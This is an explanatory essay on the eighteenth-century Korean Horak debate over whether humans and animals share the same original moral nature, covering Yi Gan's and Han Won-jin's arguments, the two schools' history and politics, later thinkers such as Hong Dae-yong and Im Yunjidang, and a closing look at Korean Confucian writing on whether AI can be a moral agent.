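# The Korean Horak debate on human and animal nature, and its use in thinking about the moral status of AI

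## What did the Horak debate ask, and in what terms?

The Horak debate was a dispute among Neo-Confucian scholars in Korea under the Joseon dynasty (1392–1910). It began in 1709, when two students of the same teacher, Yi Gan (1677–1727) and Han Won-jin (1682–1751), disagreed over whether human beings and other beings have the same original nature. Other scholars took sides and formed two schools, and the debate continued for about a century in letters, essays and finally court politics. Neo-Confucianism was a revival of Confucian thought that Zhu Xi (1130–1200) had systematized in Song-dynasty China and that Joseon had adopted as its state doctrine.

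The Horak debate asked whether animals have the same moral nature as humans. Since Mencius, in the fourth century BC, Confucians had taken feelings such as pity for someone in pain as evidence that everyone is born with a moral nature. A dog might have that same nature but lack the means to show it, or it might have a different and lesser one. Yi Gan held that the nature is the same, and Han Won-jin that it differs. As Hong points out in *Is the Morality of Human Beings Superior to the Morality of Non-Human Beings?* (2011), neither side doubted that other creatures have some morality. Stock examples were wolves, whose care for their young showed benevolence, and ants, whose service to a ruler showed righteousness.

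Korean scholars call this part of the debate *inmulseong dongi ron*, the discussion of whether the natures of humans (*in*) and things (*mul*) are the same or different. The usual English phrase, "animal nature", is a little narrow. Yi Jae (1680–1746), who argued on Yi Gan's side, specified that *mul* includes birds, beasts, grass and trees.

Philosophers today would probably treat this as a question about moral status. A being has moral status if others owe it moral consideration for its own sake, and not only because it is useful or belongs to somebody. A moral agent can act rightly or wrongly, and a moral patient can be wronged. Most adults are both, while a newborn baby is a patient but not yet an agent. The Joseon scholars had none of these terms. They argued about whether a creature's nature contains benevolence and righteousness, which is closer to a question about agency than about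 being a patient. Hong therefore compares the debate to the work of Frans de Waal and Marc Bekoff, who have argued from the behaviour of apes and dogs that these animals have something like a moral sense. The subjects are similar, but the comparison is misleading about method, because de Waal observed chimpanzees making up after fights, while Yi Gan and Han Won-jin argued from classical texts and a theory of what things consist of.

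### Li, qi and the two natures

The theory has two basic terms. Li (理), usually translated as "principle", is the order that makes each thing what it is and that all things share. Qi (氣), or "material force", is the stuff of which all things consist, and it varies in clarity and balance. (Books on Korea often spell them *i* and *ki* or *gi*, after the Korean pronunciation.) Van Norden (2013), in *Few Are Able to Appreciate the Flavours*, explains that everything, from a speck of dust to Confucius, has li complete, and every difference comes from qi. Humans differ from flowers because their qi is clearer and lets more of the li show in what they do. Two otherwise identical bulldogs are distinct because each has its own portion of qi in its own place. Robber Zhi, the tradition's standard villain, has li as fully as the sage-king Shun, but his qi is turbid. He could have clarified it by moral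 effort, since nobody's qi is permanently fixed.

A dog, for example, begins with li, which Heaven confers on it as on everything else, and nothing about li at this stage is particular to dogs. Qi gives the dog a body. Qi divides into yin and yang and then into the five phases of wood, fire, earth, metal and water, and the dog receives a particular mixture of these, more or less clear and more or less unbalanced. Zhu Xi's followers called the result its temperament (氣質), meaning its whole physical constitution and not just its mood, and they thought humans had the best temperament of any creature. Once li is in a temperament, it is called the dog's nature (性). When the temperament ceases to exist, Hong explains, the nature is just li again.

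Li comes before qi in explanation, not in time, so a dog's li does not exist separately before the dog is born. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Korean Confucianism* quotes Zhu Xi as saying that neither li nor qi comes before the other, although anyone who traces their origin has to put li first.

There are then two ways to talk about the dog's nature. Its temperamental nature (氣質之性) is its nature considered together with the particular qi that composes it. Its original nature (本然之性) is the same nature considered apart from the quality of that qi. Temperamental nature varies from creature to creature and contains both good and bad, while original nature is wholly good. Zhu Xi's followers counted only original nature as nature proper, so the debate was about original nature. Everyone accepted that dogs and people differ in temperament.

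Original nature also has content, the Five Virtues of benevolence, righteousness, propriety, wisdom and fidelity. They belong to a being's nature before it has done anything, so they are not acquired good habits, as the word "virtue" might suggest. Feelings are the evidence for them. Pity comes from benevolence, shame at one's own wrongdoing from righteousness, deference to others from propriety, and the sense of right and wrong from wisdom. Fidelity has no corresponding feeling in this scheme, and writers often named only the other four and left fidelity implied. Each virtue also has a partner among the phases of qi (wood for benevolence, metal for righteousness, fire for propriety, water for wisdom, earth for fidelity). This pairing tied the moral vocabulary to the physical one, and it allowed someone to argue that a creature with poor qi of one phase must be poor in the matching virtue.

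Nature is li inside a particular being, and original nature is that nature with the quality of the qi left out of account. These definitions don't settle how much to leave out. Yi Gan left out everything that makes a creature a dog, so only li remained, and li is the same in the dog and its owner. Han Won-jin left out only what makes one dog better or worse than another, so what remained could still be a dog's nature.

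### Zhu Xi's two commentaries

Both men had to keep to Zhu Xi's reading of the Four Books, the short canon he had assembled for students. His commentaries on them were orthodox in Korea, and other readings were heterodox. Neither man could settle the matter by picking the tidier definition, because the commentaries contained support for both positions.

The *Doctrine of the Mean*, one of the Four Books, begins, in James Legge's translation, "What Heaven has conferred is called THE NATURE". Zhu Xi comments that humans and other beings each receive at birth the li that Heaven confers on them, and that this li makes up the Five Virtues. His comment doesn't distinguish between humans and other beings, so taken alone, it implies that a dog has all five virtues.

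The other passage is *Mencius* 6A:3, where Mencius argues with Gaozi, a rival who holds that "nature" just means being alive. Mencius asks whether, in that case, a dog's nature is the same as an ox's, and an ox's the same as a human being's. He clearly expects the answer no. Zhu Xi agrees in his comment, asking how other creatures could obtain benevolence, righteousness, propriety and wisdom whole and in their pure form. Chae Ji-hong (1683–1741), a supporter of Han Won-jin, quoted this line against opponents who kept citing the *Doctrine of the Mean*, and compared them to people feeling an elephant in the dark.

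The two comments do not directly contradict each other. A creature might receive all the virtues but not receive them whole, or receive them whole but be unable to use them. Zhu Xi related the two points of view in a formula that Yi Hyeon-ik (1678–1717), another scholar on Han's side, cited with admiration: all beings have the same li and different qi when considered from their one source, but similar qi and completely different li when considered in their different bodies. The formula does not settle the dispute, because it does not specify which point of view to use when talking about *original nature*.

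So each side had to explain a text that seemed to contradict its position. More than a century after the debate began, Hong Jik-pil (1776–1852), who followed Yi Gan, wrote that "my eyes and my heart rejoice" on reading a colleague's argument that Mencius had meant only the temperamental natures of dogs, oxen and humans. That reading would solve the problem, but it does not fit easily with Zhu Xi's comment on the passage, which is about benevolence and righteousness, and those are supposed to be the content of original nature. Han's supporters had the opposite problem with the *Doctrine of the Mean*, where Zhu Xi attributes the Five Virtues, and not merely li, to all beings.

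### How the dispute ran

A discrepancy of this size in Zhu Xi might have troubled few people outside Korea. In China, the school of Wang Yangming had drawn many scholars away from him, but Korean scholars continued to follow him and studied his theory of mind and nature in great detail. In the sixteenth century they had already had a long controversy over it, the Four-Seven Debate, about how moral feelings relate to ordinary emotions. One participant was Yi I (1536–1584), better known by his pen name Yulgok, whose intellectual heirs came to dominate the Noron, or "Old Doctrine", the strongest political faction of the early eighteenth century. According to Lee, in *The Horak Debate from the Reign of King Sukjong to King Sunjo* (2011), Noron scholars since Song Si-yeol, their leading figure in the seventeenth century, had set out to master all of Zhu Xi's work and resolve the inconsistencies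 in it. The Horak debate grew out of that project, and its participants shared a canon, a party and often a teacher.

Han Won-jin and Yi Gan both studied under Kwon Sang-ha, a pupil of Song's in Chungcheong province. Han had worked out his theory of nature by 1708. Yi criticized it the following year at a gathering of Kwon's students at the Hansansa temple, and the two debated until 1713, when Kwon ruled for Han. Meanwhile, in Seoul, the students of Kim Chang-hyeop and his brother Kim Chang-heup had begun discussing much the same question. Their discussion ended in 1715, when Kim Chang-heup ruled that human and animal natures are the same. In 1716 the two circles began to compare conclusions and found that they had reached opposite ones.

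The schools took their names from their regions. Hoseo is an old name for Chungcheong, so Han's followers became the Ho school. Nakha refers to the area around Seoul and Gyeonggi, so the scholars there who agreed with Yi Gan became the Nak school. "Horak" joins the two names, with *nak* pronounced *rak*. The regional names fit the leaders less well than the followers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places Yi Gan in Gyeonggi, but Lee counts him among the early figures of the Ho line, which makes sense because he was Kwon's student. Conversely, Yi Hyeon-ik came from Kim Chang-heup's circle in Seoul but took the Ho position.

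Apart from some letters, the debate then paused for almost thirty years. The rival Soron faction took power in 1721, and dozens of senior Noron officials and their sons died in the purge that followed, which gave the survivors reasons to stay united. The argument resumed in 1745, when a student of Yi Jae's visited Han Won-jin and Han criticised Yi Jae's views. This second phase was harsher, with each school calling the other an enemy of Confucianism and gaining allies among the court parties. The Ho side was in favour for the last time after 1800, then lost its patrons, and by 1807 most of its leading men had been condemned in a treason case. Hong notes that some scholars were still arguing about the philosophical question at the start of the twentieth century.

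The debate also covered two questions besides the one about humans and animals. The first was whether the unaroused mind (*mibal*, 未發), the state of the mind before any feeling or thought arises, is purely good or already affected by the quality of a person's qi. The *Doctrine of the Mean* describes this state as one of balance. The second was whether sages and ordinary people have the same mind. Some historians treat these as a single question, and the two are connected, because if qi affects even the unaroused mind, a sage with clear qi starts out with a better one than an ordinary person. The dispute over animals also depends on how deep the influence of qi goes.

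The dispute over the unaroused mind also gives a reason to doubt the common view that the Ho school was dogmatic and the Nak school open-minded. Na (2023), in *Perspectives on the Horak debate*, recounts that Song Si-yeol rebuked a student for suggesting that impure qi could spoil the unaroused mind. Kwon Sang-ha and Han Won-jin, Song's recognised successors and supposedly the guardians of orthodoxy, came much closer to the student's view than to Song's. They reached this position by applying Yulgok's doctrine, that li and qi are always found together, more strictly than Song had been willing to.

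Of the three questions, only *inmulseong dongi ron* concerns beings other than humans, and it is the subject here. The other two are discussed where its arguments depend on them.

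## Why did Yi Gan say the natures are the same and Han Won-jin say they differ?

Yi Gan and Han Won-jin agreed that li is the same in everything and that qi varies. They disagreed about whether the Five Virtues depend on qi. Yi thought that benevolence and the other virtues are li, so every creature has them. Han thought that li amounts to complete benevolence only in a creature with suitable qi.

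### Yi Gan's one source

Yi's argument depends on his claim that the Five Virtues, original nature and the Great Ultimate (太極, the Neo-Confucian term for li as the ultimate origin of the world) are different names for one thing, li. Since a dog has the same li as its owner, it has the same original nature and all five virtues. It has them in full, because Yi held that li has no parts, so a creature can't receive only some of it.

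Yi called this the view from the "one source" (一原). In a passage Hong quotes, Yi explains that the source is "one" because it is a single thing to begin with, not a set of linked things that people treat as a unit.

The other way to look at creatures is by their different bodies. Humans have upright and open qi, while other creatures have lopsided and blocked qi. Human qi may still be clear or turbid, and the qi of other creatures may be partly open or completely blocked. Considered this way, Yi wrote, a dog's nature is not the same as an ox's, and Robber Zhi's is not the same as Shun's.

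Yi's argument relies heavily on comparing animals with Zhi. Confucians already disregarded Zhi's turbid qi when they credited him with the same nature as Shun. Yi disregarded the dog's blocked qi in the same way and concluded that other beings have the same nature as humans. Anyone who wants to exclude the dog has to explain why they disregard Zhi's qi but not the dog's.

Hong explains both men's views with Zhu Xi's comparison of li to the moon, which appears in every river and lake but remains one moon in the sky. Imagine a full moon over four ponds. Shun's pond is clear and still and shows a perfect disc. Zhi's is full of stirred-up mud, so the disc is dim and broken. The dog's pond and the ox's lie under trees, and each shows only a sliver of the moon, from a different side. (The trees are added to Zhu Xi's image to distinguish blocked qi from muddy qi. Mud can settle, which is why Zhi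 could have reformed.) For Yi, original nature is what the ponds reflect, which is the whole moon in every case, and temperamental nature is how the reflection looks, which differs from pond to pond. For Han, original nature is like the reflection in a particular pond, and a description that leaves out the pond describes the moon in the sky, which stands for li.

In a passage that Hong quotes, Yi says that humans and animals have the same Five Virtues, including benevolence, but that upright and open qi can put them into action and lopsided, blocked qi cannot. Hong softens "cannot" to "could not sufficiently", which is probably right, since Yi allowed that the qi of some animals is partly open. Yi's words count against the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's claim that he thought animals, like humans, had the potential to manifest the "original mind".

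Yi is firmer in another passage, translated in Moon and Kim's (2011) *Discussions of the Uniqueness of the Sage's Mind-and-Heart in the Horak Debate*. He says that every creature has a mind, but only humans have "bright virtue" (明德), the mind's power to know li and act on it. He adds that any human can aspire to become a sage like Shun, but animals cannot. So for Yi, a dog has a complete moral nature but shows at most a little of it.

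### Han Won-jin's three levels

Han accepted that li is the same in all things if we disregard their bodies, but he denied that li considered this way is already benevolence and righteousness. To show where the virtues arise, he divided nature into three levels. *More details on the Horak Debate*, a FutureLearn course page from Sungkyunkwan University, calls them universal, species-dependent and individualized nature.

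Universal nature (超形氣, "beyond physical form") is li considered without any body, and Han said that "Great Ultimate" refers to this. Species nature (因氣質, "on account of temperament") is the li of the qi that makes up a certain kind of creature. All humans share one species nature, and dogs and oxen have others. Individual nature (雜氣質, "mixed with temperament") is the same li taken together with the quality of one creature's own qi. Han wrote that people at this level are hard or soft and good or bad in endless variety, and he equated it with temperamental nature. He placed the Five Virtues at the level of the species and defended species nature as original nature.

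Han's reasoning starts from the virtues having five names. Yi agreed that li by itself has no divisions, so it is hard to see what in li could distinguish benevolence from righteousness. Han found the distinction in the phases of qi, each of which is paired with a virtue. For him, benevolence is just the name for the li of wood, so without the phases there would still be li but no benevolence.

The ordinary Neo-Confucian use of the word "nature" also supported Han, since it meant li inside a particular being. His ally Yun Bong-gu (1681–1767) wrote that "li" is a word for what all things have in common, while people use the word "nature" on account of qi. By that standard, universal nature is hardly a nature. Han was willing to call it "original nature" too, as Hong points out, but he regarded it as li in the abstract and not as the nature that any creature has.

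The concept of species nature let Han explain how Robber Zhi could share Shun's good nature. Zhi's qi is turbid, but like Shun's it contains all five phases in full, so his nature contains all five virtues in full. A dog's qi does not contain all five phases in full, so Han could count this as a difference in nature while disregarding the turbidity of Zhi's qi. His view therefore fit Mencius's teachings that all humans share a good nature and that a dog's nature differs from an ox's.

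Everyone agreed that original nature is wholly good, so Han had to explain how qi could determine it without spoiling it. He answered that qi determines which li he was referring to, but that he did not mix the qi itself into the description. A bicycle's design is a rough comparison. It includes wheels and a chain, and would be a different design without them, but rust on an actual chain does not make the design flawed.

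Han thought that animals have all five phases, and wrote that no creature could be born if one were missing. Hong's summary, in which tigers and wolves receive only the qi of wood, is therefore a little too strong. On Han's account, they receive all five in a badly unbalanced mixture that includes one portion of fine qi. That portion gives tigers and wolves their benevolence, and a similar one gives bees and ants their righteousness, but neither virtue is ever complete. Yi Hyeon-ik added propriety for otters and wisdom for seasonal insects, and argued that a creature with one virtue can't be said to have five.

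Kim Chang-heup, on the other side, observed that tigers love their cubs and are savage to everything else, and that bees have rulers and ministers but are not known to be filial. He concluded that such lopsided traits are not original nature, which must be present in the tiger in its complete form. Eo Yu-bong (1672–1744) likewise said that tigers have always had the other four virtues along with benevolence. The two sides therefore agreed about how tigers behave but disagreed about whether the virtues tigers never show are blocked or missing, which more observation could not have settled.

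### The objections and the replies

Han's main complaint was that Yi relied too much on the idea of the one source. Han agreed that the Great Ultimate is the one source of everything, but he saw no justification for treating the Five Virtues as the one source as well, as Yi did. He added that no ancient author had ever called benevolence and righteousness the same in humans and animals, or Yi would surely have cited him. This claim was risky, because Zhu Xi's comment on the *Doctrine of the Mean* comes close to saying so, and both Eo Yu-bong and Yi Jae relied on it. Yi Gan could also cite Zhu Xi as saying that even insects have the virtues, though only partially, but the word "partially" supported Han's view at least as well.

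Yi thought Han was wrong to bring qi into original nature. "How can anything like 'original nature limited by qi' exist?" he asked. The phrase "limited by qi" recalls Yulgok's formula that li pervades everything while qi confines it to particular forms. Yi argued that li comes before qi, and a thing comes before its name. The li of the Five Virtues must therefore come before the five phases, and the virtues must be real before anyone names them. Yi thought Han had reversed this order by deriving a name for li from a fact about qi, and he called the result a theory of Han's own making.

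Han developed the three levels to clarify his position, and they partly answer this objection. He did not say that qi produces li, and he could grant that li comes first at the universal level, but he held that li at that level is not yet benevolence. The priority argument works only for someone who already believes that the Five Virtues are li alone, which is the point in dispute.

Yi's account also has a difficulty. He says that the li of the Five Virtues exists before the five phases do, and that li has no parts. It is then unclear what makes the virtues five, other than people using five words for them. Han's account better explains why there are five.

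Han's position is weakest where he separates differences between species from differences between individuals. Yi wrote that between the sage and the ordinary person there are a thousand steps and ten thousand grades, and that animals too are blocked to varying degrees. If qi varies by degrees throughout, Han needs to explain why it affects original nature only at the boundary of the human species. He says that human qi is complete and animal qi is not, which would make the difference one of kind, but in the passages Hong quotes he asserts this without arguing for it.

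Han also objected to where Yi's view would lead. *송시열과 한원진의 미발론 비교 검토* (이, 2009), which compares Han's theory of the unaroused mind with Song Si-yeol's, quotes a letter in which Han says that heterodox teachings have always failed to draw distinctions. He wrote that saying humans and animals alike have the Five Virtues leaves no distinction between humans and beasts. Yi did draw a distinction, but he located it in the mind, writing, "What is precious, though, is the mind, not original nature."

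### How much of it is about a word?

Yi and Han used "original nature" for different things, and a good deal of the quarrel comes from that.

| What one considers | Who shares it | Han's term | Yi's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li without any body | All beings | Universal nature, which he also allowed as "original nature" | Original nature, including the Five Virtues |
| Li as the li of a species' qi | All members of the species | Original nature, including the Five Virtues | Temperamental nature |
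| Li mixed with an individual's qi | Nobody else | Temperamental nature | Temperamental nature |

"Humans and dogs have the same original nature" is true in Yi Gan's sense of "original nature" and false in Han Won-jin's main sense, so the two men need not be contradicting each other. Both thought that the li in a dog is the same as the li in a person, and that a dog shows less virtue than a person because of its qi. Yi Hyeon-ik, who was on Han's side, even allowed that all beings can be said to receive the Five Virtues, provided this refers only to what Heaven bestows. He did not think it described the nature a creature ends up with.

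Clearer terms do not, however, remove the disagreement over where the Five Virtues belong in the table. Both men used "benevolence" to mean the source of pity for someone in pain, but they disagreed about whether a dog has it in full. Dogs' qi does not in fact become as open as a person's, but if it did, Yi would say that a benevolence already in the dog had begun to show, while Han would say that the dog had gained a new nature. An observer would see the same behaviour in either case, so the disagreement is not about anything dogs do. It is about whether moral goodness belongs to the order of all things or arises only in creatures of the right constitution.

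### The unaroused mind

If original nature is nature considered apart from the quality of qi, is anyone ever actually in that condition? The obvious candidate was the unaroused mind. Zhu Xi did not settle the question, and Yoo (2017), in *The Significance of the Concept of Mibal 未發 in the Horak Debate*, attributes the controversy partly to the ambiguity of Zhu Xi's account.

Yi at first assigned original nature to the unaroused mind and temperamental nature to the aroused one. Han objected that this puts original nature before temperament and leaves it hanging in mid-air. He held that the two natures are one thing described in two ways, as li alone and as li together with its qi, and that both descriptions always apply. 이 recounts that Yi then revised his position, conceding that the unaroused mind has qi but maintaining that this qi is completely pure in sages and ordinary people alike.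 Yi compared such a mind to still water or a bright mirror, and argued that if the qi were even slightly turbid, the li could not be pure either.

Modern summaries disagree about what Han thought of this qi. The Stanford Encyclopedia says he thought it had to be originally good or in equilibrium. FutureLearn says he thought the unaroused state could rest on qi and still be wholly righteous. *Philosophical Implications of the Discussion of Mibal in the Horak Debate* (2011) says he thought qi was present but did not function.

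Han's own texts support this last account. In a passage that Moon and Kim translate, he says that the unaroused mind is clear and bright and contains only good, which is presumably where the other summaries come from. But he then adds that "there has never been a moment" when it lacked degrees of purity and clarity. In another text, quoted by 이, he explains that the differences people are born with remain in the unaroused mind but cannot act then, so they do not harm the goodness of their nature. Han therefore thought that the state is good but the qi is uneven, like a pond whose mud has sunk to the bottom, whereas Yi thought that the pond has no mud for the moment.

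이 asks how unevenness that has no effect differs from no unevenness at all, and finds that Han never clearly explained it. Another passage from Moon and Kim gives at least a partial answer. Han says there that an ordinary person's mind is in balance for an instant, then immediately becomes dark and distracted and loses that balance. So the unevenness, like sunken mud, does affect what happens next.

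This dispute bears on the animals because each man needed something that all humans share and no dog has. For Han, this was species nature. He held that the mind is just qi and varies from person to person, and he accused Yi of believing in "two minds and two qi" because Yi treated the qi of the mind as finer than the qi of flesh and blood. Yi thought everything has the same nature, so he relied instead on the mind, with its bright virtue and its pure unaroused state. He thought that if even this differed between sages and ordinary people, nobody would have a standard by which to correct their uneven qi. Han therefore held that people have the same nature but minds of unequal quality, while Yi held that people are equal in both but share their nature with dogs.

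## What followed for animals and for other people?

Yi Gan thought that a dog has all five virtues. In the passages that modern scholars quote, he does not conclude that people should therefore not beat or eat dogs, though this might seem to follow. Han Won-jin, who worried a good deal about where Yi's view would lead, does not accuse him of drawing that conclusion either. Han feared that people would lose sight of the difference between themselves and beasts.

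### From a shared nature to a claim

The Five Virtues are capacities for acting well. Saying that a dog has them means that it could act well if its qi allowed, but does not settle what people owe the dog. Concluding that people may not harm animals requires a further premise, and neither school's arguments include one. Both schools studied nature to learn how a person becomes a sage, and Yi himself said that animals cannot become sages.

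The simplest premise to add is that anything with a complete moral nature has a claim not to be harmed. This would protect far too much on Yi Jae's view. He held that grass and trees also have the five virtues, so the premise would rule out eating plants as well as animals. Yi Gan would probably have rejected it for another reason. He wrote that the mind, not original nature, is precious, and he thought that only humans have bright virtue. A premise that ties worth to bright virtue fits what he wrote better, but it gives animals no claim.

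If the capacity to suffer is enough to give animals a moral claim, the debate is irrelevant to whether they have one. A dog feels a kick just as much whether its benevolence is incomplete, as Han thought, or complete but blocked.

Confucians did have a reason for kindness to animals that did not depend on the animals' virtues. In the *Mencius* (1A:7), King Xuan of Qi cannot bear the sight of a frightened ox on its way to slaughter, so he orders his men to slaughter a sheep instead. Mencius takes this as proof that the king has the beginnings of benevolence, and asks why his kindness reaches an ox but not his own people. Nobody in the story asks whether the ox has any benevolence of its own.

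Hong Jung Geun also writes about moral capacity when he puts the debate in modern terms. He reads the Nak school as holding that humans and animals are equally moral, and the Ho school as holding that humans are morally superior. "Superior" here means better able to be moral, not entitled to more consideration.

The studies of animal behaviour that Hong Jung Geun cites also favour neither school. They support the assumption, which both schools shared, that animals have some morality. He mentions Frans de Waal, Marc Bekoff and the anthropologist Christopher Boehm. Boehm defined the basis of morality as deliberately holding back behaviour that could harm a partnership, and concluded that apes have it. Bekoff attributes "moral intelligence" to mammals from mice to elephants and thinks some birds and bees probably have it as well.

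Richard Kim (2016), in *Human nature and animal nature*, argues more broadly that the debate is worth reading now because some of its key issues rest on disagreements that philosophers still have. A likely example is the disagreement over capacities that somebody never exercises. Some people have cognitive disabilities so severe that they will never make a moral judgment. To explain why such a person matters as much as anyone else, philosophers sometimes appeal to the kind of being the person is. Han's species nature would support this explanation, since on his account the person has the complete human nature and even the cleverest dog does not. Yi would say that the person and the dog both have a complete nature.

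### Hong Dae-yong, Im Yunjidang and Jeong Yak-yong

Hong Dae-yong (1731–1783) came closer than Yi Gan to saying that other creatures have equal worth. He studied for ten years at the academy of Kim Won-haeng, a leading Nak scholar, and became a central figure in Northern Learning (*Bukhak*), a movement whose members wanted Joseon to learn from Qing China. According to Kim Hyoungchan's *The Modernistic Aspects of Hong Dae-yong's Axiological View of Nature*, Hong kept the Nak doctrine that li is the same in everything but took away most of li's power. He asked how anyone could know that li governs the world when it has no sound, colour or smell. He also argued that if li is bad wherever qi is bad, then li merely follows qi. He understood li as benevolence, the vitality that makes things live and grow. Because humans, animals and plants all have this vitality and form from the same qi, he concluded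 that they are equal.

His *Uisan mundap* ("Dialogue on Mount Ui") explains this in terms of points of view. Humans show propriety in the five human relationships, animals in flocking together and feeding one another, and plants in growing and flowering. Humans, judging from their own position, consider themselves precious and other things lowly. Other things, judging from theirs, would reverse the ranking, but all are equal from heaven's point of view.

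Hong Dae-yong gives each kind of creature its own propriety, whereas Yi Gan measured the dog by the human virtues and found them present but blocked. Hong resembles Han in this respect, but he does not rank the kinds. Equal worth is also much closer to moral status than an equal capacity for virtue is. Even so, Hong seems to have wanted humility from people more than protection for animals. According to Kim Hyoungchan, Hong thought that the sages learned their morality and technology from nature, and that people should keep learning from it. He accepted that nobody can forbid people to eat, dress and build houses, and asked only that they avoid waste and show. He also regarded plants as equal, so his view can hardly amount to a ban on killing.

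In *역사 속에서 살펴본 호락논쟁*, a review of Lee's 2018 book on the Horak debate, Heo (2019) warns against relying too heavily on the *Dialogue*. Hong Dae-yong also worked from Neo-Confucian theories of li and qi and of civilised and barbarian peoples, and Heo prefers, for now, to treat him as a figure scholars do not yet understand.

Im Yunjidang (1721–1793), one of the few women in Joseon who wrote on Neo-Confucian philosophy, drew an egalitarian conclusion from a premise closer to Han's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, she held that each thing or species has its own embodied nature. But she thought physical differences leave women's original nature intact, so women have the same moral potential as men and can become sages through self-cultivation. The encyclopedia reports that Han did not count women and children among those with the sage's pure qi. But his own theory makes it hard to exclude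 women from sagehood. If all humans share one species nature, with the virtues complete, then women have it too, and Han agreed with everyone else that people can improve their qi by effort.

It is easier to argue from a capacity to a claim for women than for dogs. Families in Joseon did not let women officiate at ancestral rites, and expected them to obey their fathers, husbands and even sons. If a woman can become a sage, she has a reason to study and other people have a reason to teach her. The theory was meant to guide moral learning, so it mattered a great deal who could learn.

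Jeong Yak-yong (1762–1836, pen name Dasan) kept much of the Neo-Confucian vocabulary but gave up the framework that Yi and Han shared. Like Han, he ranked humans above animals, but his reason was that the human mind has a penetrating insight that lets people choose how to act. In his view, people have natural propensities to act both morally and selfishly, so they are not virtuous by nature. If he was right, anyone who asks whether a dog has the same complete virtues as its owner is wrongly assuming that the owner was born with them.

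Jeong also thought that above humans there are spirits, which are conscious but contain no qi. So he did not think consciousness requires any material constitution. He distinguished humans from animals by their ability to choose, which is a condition for praise and blame. An animal that cannot choose is not responsible for what it does, but Jeong's distinction leaves open whether it is wrong to hurt the animal.

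### Commoners, sages and the Qing

Historians have mostly asked what the debate meant for people. Moon and Kim think the dispute over whether sages and commoners have the same mind should be understood in the context of late Joseon's serious social inequality and the scholar-officials' sense of identity. Officials justified their position by their moral learning, and if commoners start with the same mind as sages, less of the difference between them is fixed at birth. On the usual reading, the Ho school defended social hierarchy and the interests of the local gentry, while the Nak school was optimistic that people of every class could improve.

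Relations with China raised a similar issue. Manchus, whom Joseon scholars regarded as barbarians, had ruled there as the Qing dynasty since 1644. In a 1747 letter that Na cites, Han himself connected the two issues, listing three distinctions that scholars of his day failed to draw. He repeated his usual complaint that they gave humans and animals the same virtues. He said they also erased the line between Confucians and Buddhists by calling the mind good, as Buddhists did, and the line between the civilised and the barbarian by honouring Xu Heng, a Confucian who had served the Mongol rulers of China. Historians have often said that Northern Learning, which viewed the Qing more favourably, grew out of the Nak school.

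Lee traces the debate to the Noron project of refining Neo-Confucian logic, but he also holds that philosophical differences appeared in political ideology. In his 2018 book, as Heo summarizes it, Lee presents the two schools as people of principle and people willing to revise, who responded differently to a new period of peace in East Asia.

Na finds this kind of contrast too neat, and has good evidence. In 1724 Yi Gan wrote a petition that Han could also have written, calling for the punishment of the rival Soron faction and praising Song Si-yeol's legacy for teaching Joseon to keep barbarians at a distance. Yi Jae, who led the Nak side in the second half of the debate, was just as hard on the Soron. Han supported a household tax, payable in cloth, on everyone from ministers down to the lowest ranks. When an opponent objected that this would damage the dignity of the upper class, Han replied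 that the tax was worth it even if it did. Na also points out that Han's remark about confusing fathers with sons, which historians have quoted as a defence of social rank, was part of his explanation of why Heaven's command and human nature are different concepts.

Heo adds cases that fit the usual reading badly. Yi Ik praised the Qing for appointing officials by ability, and Go Si-eon praised the honesty of a Qing envoy who came in 1712, but neither man was connected to the Nak school. The followers of Yi Hwang, whose school was the main rival of Yulgok's, debated human and animal nature among themselves without arriving at a new view of the Qing. So scholars could admire the Qing without believing that humans and animals have the same nature, and debating that belief did not have to change their view of the Qing. Politics helps explain why the quarrel became so bitter and why Han came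 to describe it as a defence of civilisation, but not why he and Yi Gan first disagreed, since they had the same teacher and party and much the same enemies.

### Is it anachronistic to call this animal ethics?

Heo similarly suggests that scholars today may concentrate on the question of human and animal nature because it looks easy to apply to present problems, and so read their own needs into the debate. Yi Cheol-yeong (1867–1919), a Confucian much closer to the dispute, thought the more important question was how the two natures are related in the unaroused mind.

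The word *mul* is also ambiguous. Heo cites research by the historian Cho Sung-san which found that Ho scholars tended to take it to mean "beasts", while Nak scholars mostly used it for things outside oneself. A Nak scholar could then say that humans and *mul* have the same nature without thinking that a person's nature is just like an animal's. Nak scholars can't all have meant it this way, since Yi Jae explicitly included birds and beasts and Yi Gan argued about dogs and oxen by name. But even these scholars discussed animals to work out where virtue comes from, not how animals should be treated.

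The charge of anachronism is therefore largely correct as history. It has less force against someone who wants to use the debate rather than just describe it, and Heo allows for this by separating the search for the debate's present meaning from the attempt to understand what its participants were doing. A philosopher today can borrow Yi Gan's or Han Won-jin's account of moral nature for an argument about animals, as long as it is clear that the premise about what people owe animals is new. Hong Dae-yong offers a better Joseon precedent because he directly compared the worth of humans and other beings, though he left people free to eat those beings.

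## What does the debate say about AI, and who has used it so?

No published argument about AI seems to start from the Horak debate. Searches pairing the debate's Korean names with the Korean words for artificial intelligence, robots and the posthuman found none. The searches were limited and left out the main Korean databases of journal articles, so such a paper may exist.

Historians have connected the debate to other present-day problems. According to Heo, Lee's 2018 book mentions multiculturalism, sexual minorities, disabled people, refugees and state-issued textbooks. It also mentions the Valladolid debate of 1550–51, in which Spanish theologians argued over whether the indigenous people of the Americas were equal human beings. These topics all concern how people treat other people, and they do not include AI.

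### Korean writing on Confucianism and AI

Several philosophers have approached AI from other parts of the Confucian tradition. In *An Experimental Discussion on the Possibility of Artificial Moral Agent in Neo-Confucianism*, Choi Bok-Hee (2023) asks whether a computer could simulate a Neo-Confucian moral agent. Choi draws on Yulgok, who described the mind as plainly as if it were a body and paid more attention to how it works in practice than to inborn moral capacity. Yulgok explained the mind's activity as an "automatic pattern" (機自爾) of qi and taught people how to cultivate themselves until the pattern followed moral principles. Choi examines whether a formal description could capture a mind in which those principles take priority.

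One difficulty is that such a machine might do the right thing without being aware of it. Choi thinks Neo-Confucians could not accept unconscious morality in cultivating oneself (修己) but could accept it in governing others (治人), where an impersonal system may be enough. Choi therefore turns to Yulgok's proposals for political reform. Yulgok died more than a century before Yi Gan and Han Won-jin disagreed. Choi's question also differs from theirs, because it is about whether a machine can act morally rather than whether it has the same nature as its makers.

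*Digital Confucius and Virtuous AI* (Seok, 2024), an article in the *Journal of Confucian Philosophy and Culture*, begins with Confucius's remark that a gentleman is not a vessel. This seems to rule out a virtuous machine, since a machine is a tool with a set function. Seok thinks Confucian AI is possible if developers stop treating virtue as a list of rules to program. An AI could learn the duties of a role, such as adviser or companion, through its dealings with a particular person. Seok complains that ChatGPT and Gemini treat users generically and anonymously.

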